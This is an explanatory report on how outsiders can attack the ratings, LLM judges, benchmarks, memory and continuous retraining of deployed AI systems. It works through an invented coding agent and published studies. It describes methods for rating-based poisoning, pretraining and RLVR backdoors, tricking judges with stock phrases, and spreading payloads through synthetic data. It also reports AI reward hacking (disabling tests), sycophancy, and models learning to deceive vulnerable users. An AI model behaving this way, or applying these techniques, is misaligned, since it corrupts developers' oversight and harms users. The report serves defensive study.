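# Attacks on the automated evaluation, synthetic feedback and continuous training of deployed AI systems

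## How do deployed AI systems test, label and retrain themselves, and where can an outsider reach in?

Companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and similar AI systems keep changing them after release. They record how people use a system, have other AI models grade its answers, train it further on the results, and run automated tests to decide whether the new version should replace the old one. Much of the material in this process comes from outside the company, from users, websites and suppliers. An outsider who shapes that material can sometimes change a test score, a training signal or the system itself without breaking into anyone's computers. Security researchers use the term attack surface for all the points where an outsider can put something into a system that changes what it does.

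These systems run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with a long phase called pretraining, which uses text that developers gather largely from the web. All later training is post-training, which shapes how the model answers and acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the post-training steps for ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses from humans or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of signals gives each one a numerical rating called the reward, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Continuous post-training means repeating post-training after release, on data from the system's own use.

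### One cycle of a coding assistant

Heron is an invented coding assistant. It is an agent, a language model that acts through tools, and it runs inside a harness, the code and instructions that let the model open files, run commands and search the web. A programmer asks Heron to fix a payroll program that books some payments in the wrong month. Heron reads the relevant files, looks up a date library's documentation online, changes four lines, runs the project's tests and reports that they pass. The programmer keeps the change and clicks the thumbs-up. Heron also saves a short written procedure for running the project's tests. A stored procedure like this is called a skill, and Heron will load it the next time someone works on the project.

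Heron's maker logs the click and the trajectory, which is the full record of the run, from the model's reasoning and tool calls to its final answer. Real companies log similar data. Under a policy that took effect on 24 April 2026, GitHub may collect training data from individual users of its assistant Copilot, including suggestions they accept or modify, their prompts, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Users can opt out, and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts enterprise accounts.

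Most users never click anything, so Heron's maker supplies the missing feedback with an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's input as one or more samples plus a context, such as grading criteria and worked examples, and its output as a score, a choice between two samples or a ranking of several. Heron's judge compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. It receives the criteria and the answers as a single run of text, which is a weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces many of the security flaws in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. An attacker can exploit this by putting commands in text that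 the model should treat as data, a technique known as prompt injection.

The clicks and the judge's verdicts form preference data, which record which of two answers is better or whether a single answer is good or bad. The data are synthetic if a model produced the answers, the labels or both. Heron's maker can use the data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good any new answer is, and then use reinforcement learning to train Heron to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Or it can skip the second model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts Heron's weights so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable and the rejected one less. DPO measures both shifts against a frozen copy of the earlier Heron, which discourages the new version from drifting too far. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only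 a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating for each answer.

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so training doesn't need anyone's preferences. The maker prepares practice environments, each with a broken piece of software and a set of tests. Heron attempts the same repair several times, earning a reward of one for each attempt that passes the tests and zero for each that fails. Training then reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The word "verifiable" is sometimes used loosely, because when the answer is free text, developers often have an LLM judge compare it with a reference solution and return yes or no.

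Training produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. The maker runs it through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure, then offers it to a small share of users and compares its results with the old version's. If the results are good enough, everyone gets the new Heron and the logging starts again. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop at the software company Cursor, which can release a new checkpoint of its coding model as often as every five hours.

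### What outlasts the conversation

Suppose the documentation page that Heron read while fixing the payroll program contained a hidden instruction, and Heron followed it. This could seriously harm that programmer, but the instruction drops out of the model's input when the session closes, and Heron is unchanged for the next user.

Other attacks persist in the system. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks by how long after planting they cause harm. Some take effect within a single model call, some within a session, and some across sessions through the agent's stored memory. The slowest are embedded in the weights or training data and may stay dormant until triggered long after release.

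Stored text can carry an attack into later sessions without any retraining. If the hidden instruction gets Heron to save a corrupted skill, every later session that loads the skill inherits the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, lists this kind of memory poisoning among the main routes of attack on agents, and notes that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source has disappeared. Companies also write lasting corrections on purpose. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework that corrects a deployed agent through human-approved rules, without changing its source code, so anyone who can influence those rules can also influence the agent.

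A change in the weights reaches further because it affects everyone who uses that checkpoint. The hidden instruction on the documentation page can also change the weights if Heron's maker trains on the trajectory in which Heron obeyed it. An attack on one session can then affect how the next version behaves.

The choice of checkpoint is a less obvious target. Heron's maker has two candidates, and a rigged benchmark ranks the worse one higher. The maker releases that one, so every user gets the worse model even though the attacker altered neither candidate's weights.

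Poisoning means placing material in a learning system's data or feedback so that the system learns and retains what the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for interference with a model during training, through its data or the training process itself. Work on agents extends it to memory, and this report uses the wider sense because it suits a system like Heron better. The system may learn a general bias, which is visible to anyone who looks, or a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

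*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training and go unnoticed in standard tests. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which came from planted documents, and then turned them into command-line agents with entirely clean post-training. When a prompt contained the trigger, a file path with the name of an AI company in it, the agent was meant to produce a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the system does what the attacker intended, was 92.7 per cent for the largest model. This overstates how often a single try works, because the researchers gave the agent 32 tries per prompt and counted one success as enough.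 But without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they scored as well as a clean model on standard tests of ability. The planted text was substantial, at about 100 million tokens, although the attack still had some success when the researchers cut its share by a factor of 200. Such a model would pass Heron's release tests unless they happened to contain the trigger.

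### Who can reach in, and where

Vassilev and colleagues name four capabilities that are useful for sorting attackers: sending queries to a model, modifying documents or web pages that it will read, altering part of its training data, and modifying its weights. These capabilities are quite separate for a model that stays fixed after release. In a loop like Heron's, an attacker who sends queries can also alter the training data, because the model is trained on those queries the following week.

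That is why an ordinary account belongs on the list. Its holder can only write prompts and rate answers, but Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that this is enough to change what a model tells everyone. Anyone who owns a website or can post on one can, without an account, place text where Heron will read it during a task or in pretraining. Chu attributes every surveyed attack on agents' tool use to agents treating what a tool returns as though it came from someone with authority, when it is the least trustworthy input they have.

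Other attackers have more direct access to the training process. The publisher of a dataset can plant or relabel examples that developers download. A contributor to a benchmark can affect its tasks, answers or scoring code. The author of a training environment decides what earns a reward. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that 200 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, regardless of dataset size. Attackers may also be suppliers of the base model, judge, labels or tools. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor in a third-party model can survive a customer's own fine-tuning.

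| What the attacker controls | Signal it corrupts | What persists | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and ratings from ordinary accounts | User feedback and the preference data that come from it | New weights after the next training run | All users of the new checkpoint |
| Web pages, files or messages that the agent reads at work | The agent's observations, and through them its trajectory | Nothing, unless the agent saves a note or skill or the maker trains on the trajectory | The user of that session; later, anyone who loads the skill or uses the retrained model |
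| Web text that developers collect for pretraining | The training text itself | A backdoor or a false belief in the weights | Anyone whose input contains the trigger or touches the subject, including customers of products built on the model |
| A public or purchased dataset | Example answers, preference data, the reward model | New weights in each model that trains on it | Users of all those models |
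| Text inside an answer that an LLM judge grades | The judge's label or score | Wrong labels in the training data, or a wrong ranking of checkpoints | All users of the next checkpoint |
| A benchmark's tasks, answers or scoring code | The test score | The choice of checkpoint | Users of the released version, and buyers who trust the score |
| A training environment: its tasks, its tests, the services it can reach | The reward on checkable tasks | New weights | All users of the new checkpoint |
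| A supplier's base model, judge, labels or tools | Whatever signal the product feeds | Flawed weights or labels, often even after the company drops the supplier | Users of every customer of that supplier |

One attack can span several rows. An attacker who controls only a web page can put text on it that Heron copies into an answer. The judge then reads that answer, and the judge's label goes into the training data.

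### Why automation adds entry points

Older systems that relied on paid human raters were vulnerable too, because raters can be careless or dishonest and a company that hires thousands of them cannot vouch for each one. Automation increases the amount of material that no one looks at. Heron produces far more trajectories than its maker could read, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviewing agents output by output becomes impractical once several work in parallel.

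The natural substitute is another model, but it may be a poor one. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) had a model search a sample of training records for signs of an attack they had planted. With the best instructions they could devise for a generic review, it raised 22 alarms, only one of them correct. They expect that a reviewer looking specifically for odd tool calls would catch the attack. The weakness therefore lies partly in the generic instructions, but defenders usually don't know what to look for.

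Automated loops also tend to use one signal for several jobs. OpenAI consulted thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users, among other figures, when it trialled new versions. In April 2025 it added a reward based on the same kind of ratings to the training of a new version, which flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. A few expert testers felt that something was off, but the trial figures looked good and OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days. That version combined several changes, and OpenAI does not attribute the whole failure to the ratings. No attacker was involved, but one could exploit this arrangement, because a check that draws on the same source as the training is unlikely to reveal that the source is bad. If Heron's maker used one LLM judge both to label its training data and to compare its checkpoints, a trick that fooled the judge during labelling would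 tend to fool it again during the comparison.

Frequent retraining leaves less time to catch problems. When releases are months apart, staff have time to examine odd data, and outsiders have time to report odd behaviour before the next round of training builds on it. With a cycle as short as Cursor's, a company can produce several checkpoints before anybody investigates a complaint. A short cycle also lets the company replace a bad checkpoint quickly, but only if someone has noticed the problem and the company has kept an earlier, clean checkpoint.

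### Attack and reward hacking

These loops can fail without an attacker. One example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward or score without doing the intended task. Training can produce this behavior because it reinforces whatever scores well. If Heron's practice environment checks only that the tests pass, a version of Heron that disables the tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the program.

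Attacks and reward hacking differ in where the goal comes from. An attacker chooses the outcome and usually wants it to stay hidden, while reward hacking produces whatever behavior earns reward, which is often conspicuous. Both can exploit the same flaw. The popular coding benchmark SWE-bench, for instance, trusts test results from an environment that the submitted code can alter. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used that flaw to make every test report a pass. The benchmark would record the same score whether a model stumbled on the trick during training or a company used it deliberately to get a flattering result.

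*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw, found by accident during training, that can also be used to attack LLM judges. The researchers were training a model on questions with reference answers, using an LLM judge to decide whether each response matched. The training collapsed into reward hacking. The model stopped solving problems and produced responses of fewer than 30 tokens, made up of stock opening phrases with no reasoning after them, which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers then gave such phrases, and even single punctuation marks, to other judges. Two large open models accepted one of the phrases as a correct answer in roughly 60 to 90 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted a punctuation mark in up to 35 per cent. Some judges did far better, with error rates around 1 per cent on one of the question sets. Anyone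 whose text is graded by one of the vulnerable judges could use the same trick.

An attacker can also rely on reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted behaviour. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, planted examples taught a model to forward users' questions to a server under the attacker's control. After the first stage of post-training, the model did this in at most 0.2 per cent of responses. It then went through reinforcement learning, with tasks and a reward that the attacker had not tampered with. The server returned correct answers, which received higher rewards than the model's own attempts, so training increased the forwarding to between 40 and 98 per cent of responses on the training tasks and between 13 and 30 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The method works only if the training environment allows outside network connections and the share of planted examples is high enough.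 When Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure on a model with a lower share, 2 per cent, the behaviour never became established.

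## Can a user change a model for everyone by rating its answers?

Experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a team from MIT and IBM, suggest that an ordinary user can change a model for everyone by writing prompts and clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers. Developers have generally seen little danger in training on such ratings, and the team lists three usual reasons: other users' ratings should outweigh one person's, preference training should change a model's tone and style but not its knowledge, and a user who can only rate the model's own words has no obvious way to introduce a falsehood. The experiments contradict the last two reasons and cast doubt on the first, although the attack was much weaker in some settings than in others.

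### How the attack works

Suppose an attacker wants a model to treat the wag, a jungle animal that Hillel and colleagues made up, as real. The model will almost never describe a wag as a jungle animal on its own, so the attacker has nothing to upvote. The attacker therefore writes a prompt that contains two answers, the false one and an ordinary one, and tells the model to pick one at random and return only that one. The attacker clicks thumbs-up if the model returns the false answer, or clicks thumbs-down and tries again if it returns the ordinary one.

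A more effective version ends the prompt with the plain question, "What is a wag?" The company's logs then contain that question, followed by the false answer and a good rating. Other users will ask the question without the random choice in front of it, so the attack succeeds only if training on the strange prompt also changes the model's answer to the ordinary one.

The trick also depends on the model following the instruction to choose at random. OpenAI's GPT-5 returned the false answer 43 per cent of the time. Of two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B returned it about 47 per cent of the time and Zephyr-7B about 68 per cent. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check. They trained the two open models, which have about 7 billion weights each, and their main results come from Zephyr.

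### What a rating does to the weights

Training turns ratings into new weights by reducing a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's answers fit the ratings better. Most of the experiments used KTO, the method that learns from single ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define a loss that comes to this:

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)\sim D}\Big[\lambda_f\Big(1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y)-z_0(x)\,]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

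- $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $f$ the rating, which is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down.
- $D$ is the set of rated answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that set.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the frozen copy of the earlier model.
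- $r_\theta(x,y)=\log\,[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of this answer.
- $z_0(x)$ is the average of $r_\theta$ over the answers that the model in training would itself give to $x$. It measures the model's overall drift from the frozen copy.
- $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how quickly $\sigma$ levels off as the answer's probability changes.
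- $\lambda_f$ is a weight that lets the developer count upvotes and downvotes differently. Hillel and colleagues leave it at one for both.

The loss shrinks when an upvoted answer's probability rises by more than the model's general drift, or when a downvoted answer becomes less probable.

Because $\sigma$ is nearly flat at both ends, KTO learns little from an answer whose probability has already moved a long way in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may help with noisy ratings from real people. If the other data have pushed an upvoted answer's probability far down, the upvote may well be a mistake, and training mostly ignores it. This offers little protection against the attack, at least early in training. The model and the frozen copy start out identical, so $r_\theta$ is zero for every answer and the loss treats a poisoned rating just like an honest one.

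DPO, the other method that Hillel and colleagues tried, works on pairs of answers to the same prompt:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $D$ is a set of such pairs, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce the loss while making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further.

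### Why the attacker wants an even split

Hillel and colleagues explain why the attack prompt should make the two answers about equally likely. The attacker has little chance to upvote the false answer if it hardly ever appears, and upvoting it barely changes the model if it already appears nearly every time.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model can give only two answers, and a single score $s$ sets the probability of the false one, $p=\sigma(s)$. Training on an upvote raises $\log p$, whose slope with respect to $s$ is $1-p$, so one upvote raises $s$ by an amount proportional to $1-p$. The false answer appears, and gets its upvote, in a fraction $p$ of the attempts. On average, then,

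$$\text{rise in } s \text{ per attempt}\;\propto\;p\,(1-p).$$

This is largest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.25. At GPT-5's rate of 0.43 it is 0.245, only 2 per cent below the maximum. At $p=0.01$ it is 0.0099, so the attacker needs about 25 times as many attempts as at 0.43 to get the same effect. Downvoting the true answer whenever it appears doubles the total but leaves the peak at $p=0.5$.

If the company limits ratings instead of prompts, an attacker with plenty of time would do better to wait for the rare answer. Each upvote is worth $1-p$, which is 0.99 for the rare answer and 0.57 for the common one.

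Real training is more complicated than this calculation. An answer consists of many tokens, the same falsehood can be worded in many ways, and every rating changes weights that also affect other answers. The calculation also covers only the attack prompt, so we cannot use it to predict how much of the change carries over to the plain question, which is what matters to other users.

### What the experiments found

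Hillel and colleagues first checked whether preference training could teach a model false facts. They gave themselves more access than a user has, putting plain questions with false, upvoted answers directly into the training data. They used 2,000 examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93 per cent of free-text answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the poisoning.

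An attacker limited to prompts and ratings was less successful. After training on the same 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, the model chose the false claim about an invented animal 51 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. Each test question had two options, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure rose to 65 per cent when the attack prompts ended with the plain question. The attack worked better with false financial news, such as a report of an emergency rise in interest rates, which the model chose about 87 per cent of the time.

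Those figures overstate the attack's effect on ordinary use, because a multiple-choice question shows the model the false claim. Most people ask open questions, where the model has to produce the claim itself. A few hundred ratings could make the model accept a falsehood it was shown, but rarely made it state one in free text. There, invented facts reached 16 per cent only when the researchers used 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them. On their conference poster, Hillel and colleagues give even lower figures for large volumes of training data, 11 per cent for invented facts and 8 per cent for false news.

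Insecure code was the exception. The attacker upvoted programs that connect to a website without checking its security certificate, which lets someone on the network impersonate the site. After training, 60 per cent of the model's open-ended answers had the flaw. The flaw is probably easier to teach than a new fact because it is one small setting that fits into many programs and already occurs in ordinary code. This is the most worrying result for a coding assistant like Heron, because a programmer who asks for code that fetches exchange rates will get code that does so, and may never look at the setting. The evidence is narrow, however, since Hillel and colleagues tested just one kind of code flaw, two invented animals and four news stories.

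The training method made a large difference. Under DPO, the model chose the false claim in only 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 5 per cent of free-text answers. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to those under KTO and conclude that the weakness is not specific to one loss. The multiple-choice figures make that comparison hard to accept. DPO did not stop the attack altogether, but the attacker's 200 ratings had very little effect.

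*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests an attacker who can supply preference pairs, which is more than a user can do. In 10 per cent of the pairs, the preferred answer takes a negative stance towards AI and the rejected one gives similar information without that stance. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), two models favoured the poisoned answer in 98.7 and 99.6 per cent of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5 and 1.3 per cent. Yet the negative stance appeared only to a limited extent when the models answered new prompts. A possible explanation is that DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, and a model can learn that ranking without becoming likely to write the preferred answer itself.

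### Do honest ratings drown out poisoned ones?

The 200 poisoned ratings made up a tenth of the data in the main experiments. A company with millions of users would collect far more honest ratings, so the threat depends on whether the attack requires a certain number of poisoned ratings or a certain share of the data.

In pretraining, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250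 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

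These results don't transfer directly to ratings, and most of the differences make the attack harder. Souly and colleagues' attacker writes the training text, and training pushes the model to reproduce it. A user can only rate what the model returns, and KTO and DPO both measure the model's change against a frozen copy of it. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor, whose trigger never occurs in clean data, so clean data cannot teach the model to respond to it normally. A false claim about wags has the same advantage because nobody else asks about wags, but one about a famous company would have to compete with honest ratings of answers about that company. Hillel and colleagues took their clean examples from a general public dataset, which probably contained few honest answers about the same news.

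Their own dilution test is better evidence, because it concerns ratings. After they mixed in 10,000 clean examples, the attack still succeeded 73 per cent of the time. They conclude that its strength depends on the number of poisoned ratings, and that adding ordinary data does not cancel it. The clean data even seemed to help the model apply the false lesson more widely. At this scale, then, honest users do not seem to outvote an attacker. But 10,000 examples is a small dataset for a large company, and the free-text results for invented facts show that an attack can require thousands of poisoned ratings.

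An attacker would probably also need more ratings if the company used a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. Souly and colleagues found that attacking GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate they tested and 90 at the lowest. Hillel and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments used a rate of 0.0001, 20 times the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO with models of similar size.

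Later training can also undo the damage. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In another test, 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour were enough to weaken a backdoor substantially, but those examples targeted the planted behaviour, which a real defender might not know. A planted claim might therefore fade from a model that is retrained every week unless the attacker kept rating its answers.

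The share of poisoned ratings can still matter when a company selects its training data. Suppose it collects 100 million ratings and trains on a random 100,000 of them. If an attacker submitted 200, an average of 0.2 would be selected, so usually none would reach the model. To get about 200 into the training data, the attacker would have to submit 200,000. Random selection therefore protects the model in a way that diluting the poisoned ratings with clean ones does not. A company that favors unusual conversations when selecting data would lose some of that protection, because the attacker's prompts are unusual.

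### How ratings changed ChatGPT without an attacker

User ratings can shift a released model even when nobody is trying to corrupt it, as an OpenAI update showed in April 2025 by making GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, more flattering. The update added a reward based on user ratings and also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

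The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before, but none of its release tests measured it, and some expert testers had been more concerned about the model's tone and style.

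In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy a flattering answer and click thumbs-up, but trust the model less after a month of such answers. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the trial figures look good.

This episode is good evidence that ratings influence the training of a major product and can affect everyone who uses it, but weak evidence that one person could have the same effect. Many users like flattery and rate it highly on every subject, whereas an attacker would be working alone on a narrow claim. But OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it can appear in any conversation, and a false answer to a rare question could last much longer.

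OpenAI also used the ratings differently from Hillel and colleagues, who trained directly on the rated answers. OpenAI used them as a reward in reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen answers that the model itself produces. Models already flatter people some of the time, so a reward for flattery can make it more common. A model training on ordinary questions would hardly ever describe a wag as a jungle animal, so a reward for that claim would almost never apply. Insecure code would be an easier target, because models sometimes write it anyway. The attacker's chances of planting the false claim would improve if the company took its training prompts from user logs, because these would include the random-choice prompts, which produce the false answer about half the time.

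Ratings may also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes training models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. A model of user feedback scored thousands of conversations, and the top sixteenth received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for good ratings, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. A release trial that averages ratings over all users could easily miss harm to such a small group.

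### Which companies train on user ratings?

AI companies in general have an incentive to train on user ratings. A post of the same title by the simulation's researchers points out that ratings cost a company nothing, can far outnumber paid annotators' labels, and let the company train directly for user satisfaction and therefore profit.

Public statements confirm training on user feedback for only a few products. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it uses thumbs ratings to teach its models, and it has described them as a reward in training a released model. Its promised reforms change how it weighs feedback but don't end the practice. Cursor retrains its coding model on live use. GitHub's Copilot policy allows training on ratings and on accepted suggestions, which can serve as implicit ratings, but doesn't explain how GitHub trains on them. A privacy policy that only permits training on chats is even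 weaker evidence, because a company can train on the text of a conversation and ignore the ratings.

A company can prevent attacks through user ratings by training only on tasks that a program can check. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one such method as essentially robust to poisoned preference data, since it uses no outside preference labels. But a program cannot check whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful, which is largely why companies want ratings. An attacker can also still poison the practice tasks, as the work on backdoors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards showed.

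If a company does use ratings, the success of an attack depends a lot on how the company turns its logs into training data. Hillel and colleagues, who contacted major providers about the attack, acknowledge that private filters may already catch prompts like theirs. Limiting how much any one account can influence training would also make the attack harder. OpenAI's two posts don't describe such a filter or limit, or give the weight of user ratings in the reward.

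## What happens when the preference data is written by other models or bought from suppliers?

When models write a company's preference data, the company relies on prompts, models and finished datasets for its labels rather than on users' clicks. Many of these inputs come from outside the company. An attacker who controls any one of them can influence far more records than a single user could rate.

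### How models write preference data

Suppose Heron's maker wants 100,000 preference pairs about repairing code. It first collects seed prompts, the requests to be answered. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources of prompts: public datasets, real users' requests and questions from crowd workers. An attacker can publish a dataset or send requests as a user. The prompts determine which subjects the data cover, and they can also carry a trigger or an instruction that shapes the answers.

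A generating model then writes two or more answers to each prompt. Heron's maker may use an earlier version of Heron or rent another company's model. Whoever supplies the generating model, or has poisoned its training data, can influence every answer.

The maker also needs written criteria for a good answer, such as correctness and brevity. If it copies them from a public template, the template's editor could add a line that favours a particular software library, which would bias all 100,000 labels towards that library. The labelling model acts as an LLM judge, using the criteria to pick the better answer in each pair. Its supplier could bias it, and anyone whose text ends up in an answer could try to trick it.

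A filter discards duplicates, broken answers and anything that looks suspicious. The attacker supplies nothing at this step but has to guess what the filter will discard. Finally, the maker trains Heron on the remaining pairs, with DPO or through a reward model. The starting checkpoint may already contain a supplier's backdoor.

A company that buys finished preference pairs leaves every step before training to the supplier. The supplier's workers or intruders can mislabel the data. The breach at Mercor, which provides training data to AI developers, shows that attackers target such suppliers too.

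### Why poison usually fades, and how it can spread

A poisoned model often doesn't pass the poison on to the data it generates. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, on data that was 2 per cent poisoned, then had it answer fresh questions from the same public datasets. Many of the standard attacks worked on this model, but the planted content appeared in at most 1.1 per cent of its answers, and usually in less than 0.5 per cent.

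Ordinary poisoning changes a model's answers only on a narrow subject or after a rare trigger. A model that has learned to disparage Donald Trump does so when a question concerns him, and few questions do. Liang and colleagues searched about 4.3 million questions in three public datasets and found that at most 0.24 per cent related to the subjects they had poisoned. An attacker can't solve this problem by adding more poison, because the company chooses the questions.

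The Virus Infection Attack hides the planted text, or payload, inside ordinary answers to unrelated questions. A generator trained on these answers learns to produce the payload whatever the question. The attacker places the payload after a phrase that is common in the training answers and that many different words can follow. No single continuation is very likely after such a phrase, so the generator can more easily learn to produce the payload there. In a stealthier version, another model writes linking text so that the payload fits its surroundings.

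| Planted content | Infection rate, ordinary poisoning | Infection rate, best choice of phrase | Infection rate, with linking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile claims about Donald Trump | 0.2% or less | 86% | 23% |
| A false value for the mathematical constant *e* | 1.1% or less | 62% | 14% |
| Claims that OpenAI is the best technology company | 0.06% or less | 88% | 58% |

Choosing the phrase carefully helps, but most of the effect comes from putting the payload inside unrelated answers. Random placement alone gave infection rates of 40 to 67 per cent.

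Hiding poison inside unrelated answers helps it spread, but it can weaken the backdoor in the generator itself. With one standard backdoor method, a trigger made the poisoned model refuse every request, but the refusal rate fell to 58 per cent when Liang and colleagues hid the poison this way. With another method, the success rate of a backdoor that produces negative replies fell from 100 to 18.5 per cent. Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests lost little or no strength. An attacker can avoid most of the loss by hiding only half the poison and planting the rest in the ordinary way. This restored the refusal backdoor to 100 per cent, with an infection rate of 79 per cent. But Liang and colleagues warn that the mixture doesn't guarantee equal strength in the models that learn from the generator.

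The experiments also covered five generations of models, each trained on the previous one's answers. The success rate of ordinary poisoning dropped sharply after the first generation, while the Virus Infection Attack's success rate held steady and even rose.

If a generator praised OpenAI in most of its answers, a person reading them would easily notice, but automatic detection is less certain. Liang and colleagues built a detector that looks for sudden jumps in a text's improbability, as measured by a language model. It caught 87 per cent of randomly placed payloads but only 29 per cent of those with a well-chosen phrase and linking text, and it wrongly flagged 14 per cent of clean samples.

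These experiments used the generator's answers directly as examples to imitate. Preference pairs should be harder to infect. If 60 per cent of answers contain the payload, and it appears independently in the two answers of a pair, then both answers contain it in 36 per cent of pairs. DPO learns from the difference between the answers, so the payload largely cancels out in those pairs. In another 48 per cent, only one answer contains it. A competent labelling model will usually choose the answer without an irrelevant remark about OpenAI, and training will then make the remark less likely. The attack would work much better if the criteria or the labelling model also favoured the payload.

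### Can poison survive when there is nothing to filter out?

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that, unlike the Virus Infection Attack, leaves no sentence for a filter to find. It builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A teacher model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a student model picks up the trait by training on the data. In one case, a student came to prefer owls after training on strings of random numbers. The effect almost disappeared when a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o, which suggested that teacher and student must start from the same weights. If so, an attacker would need access to a model closely related to the victim's.

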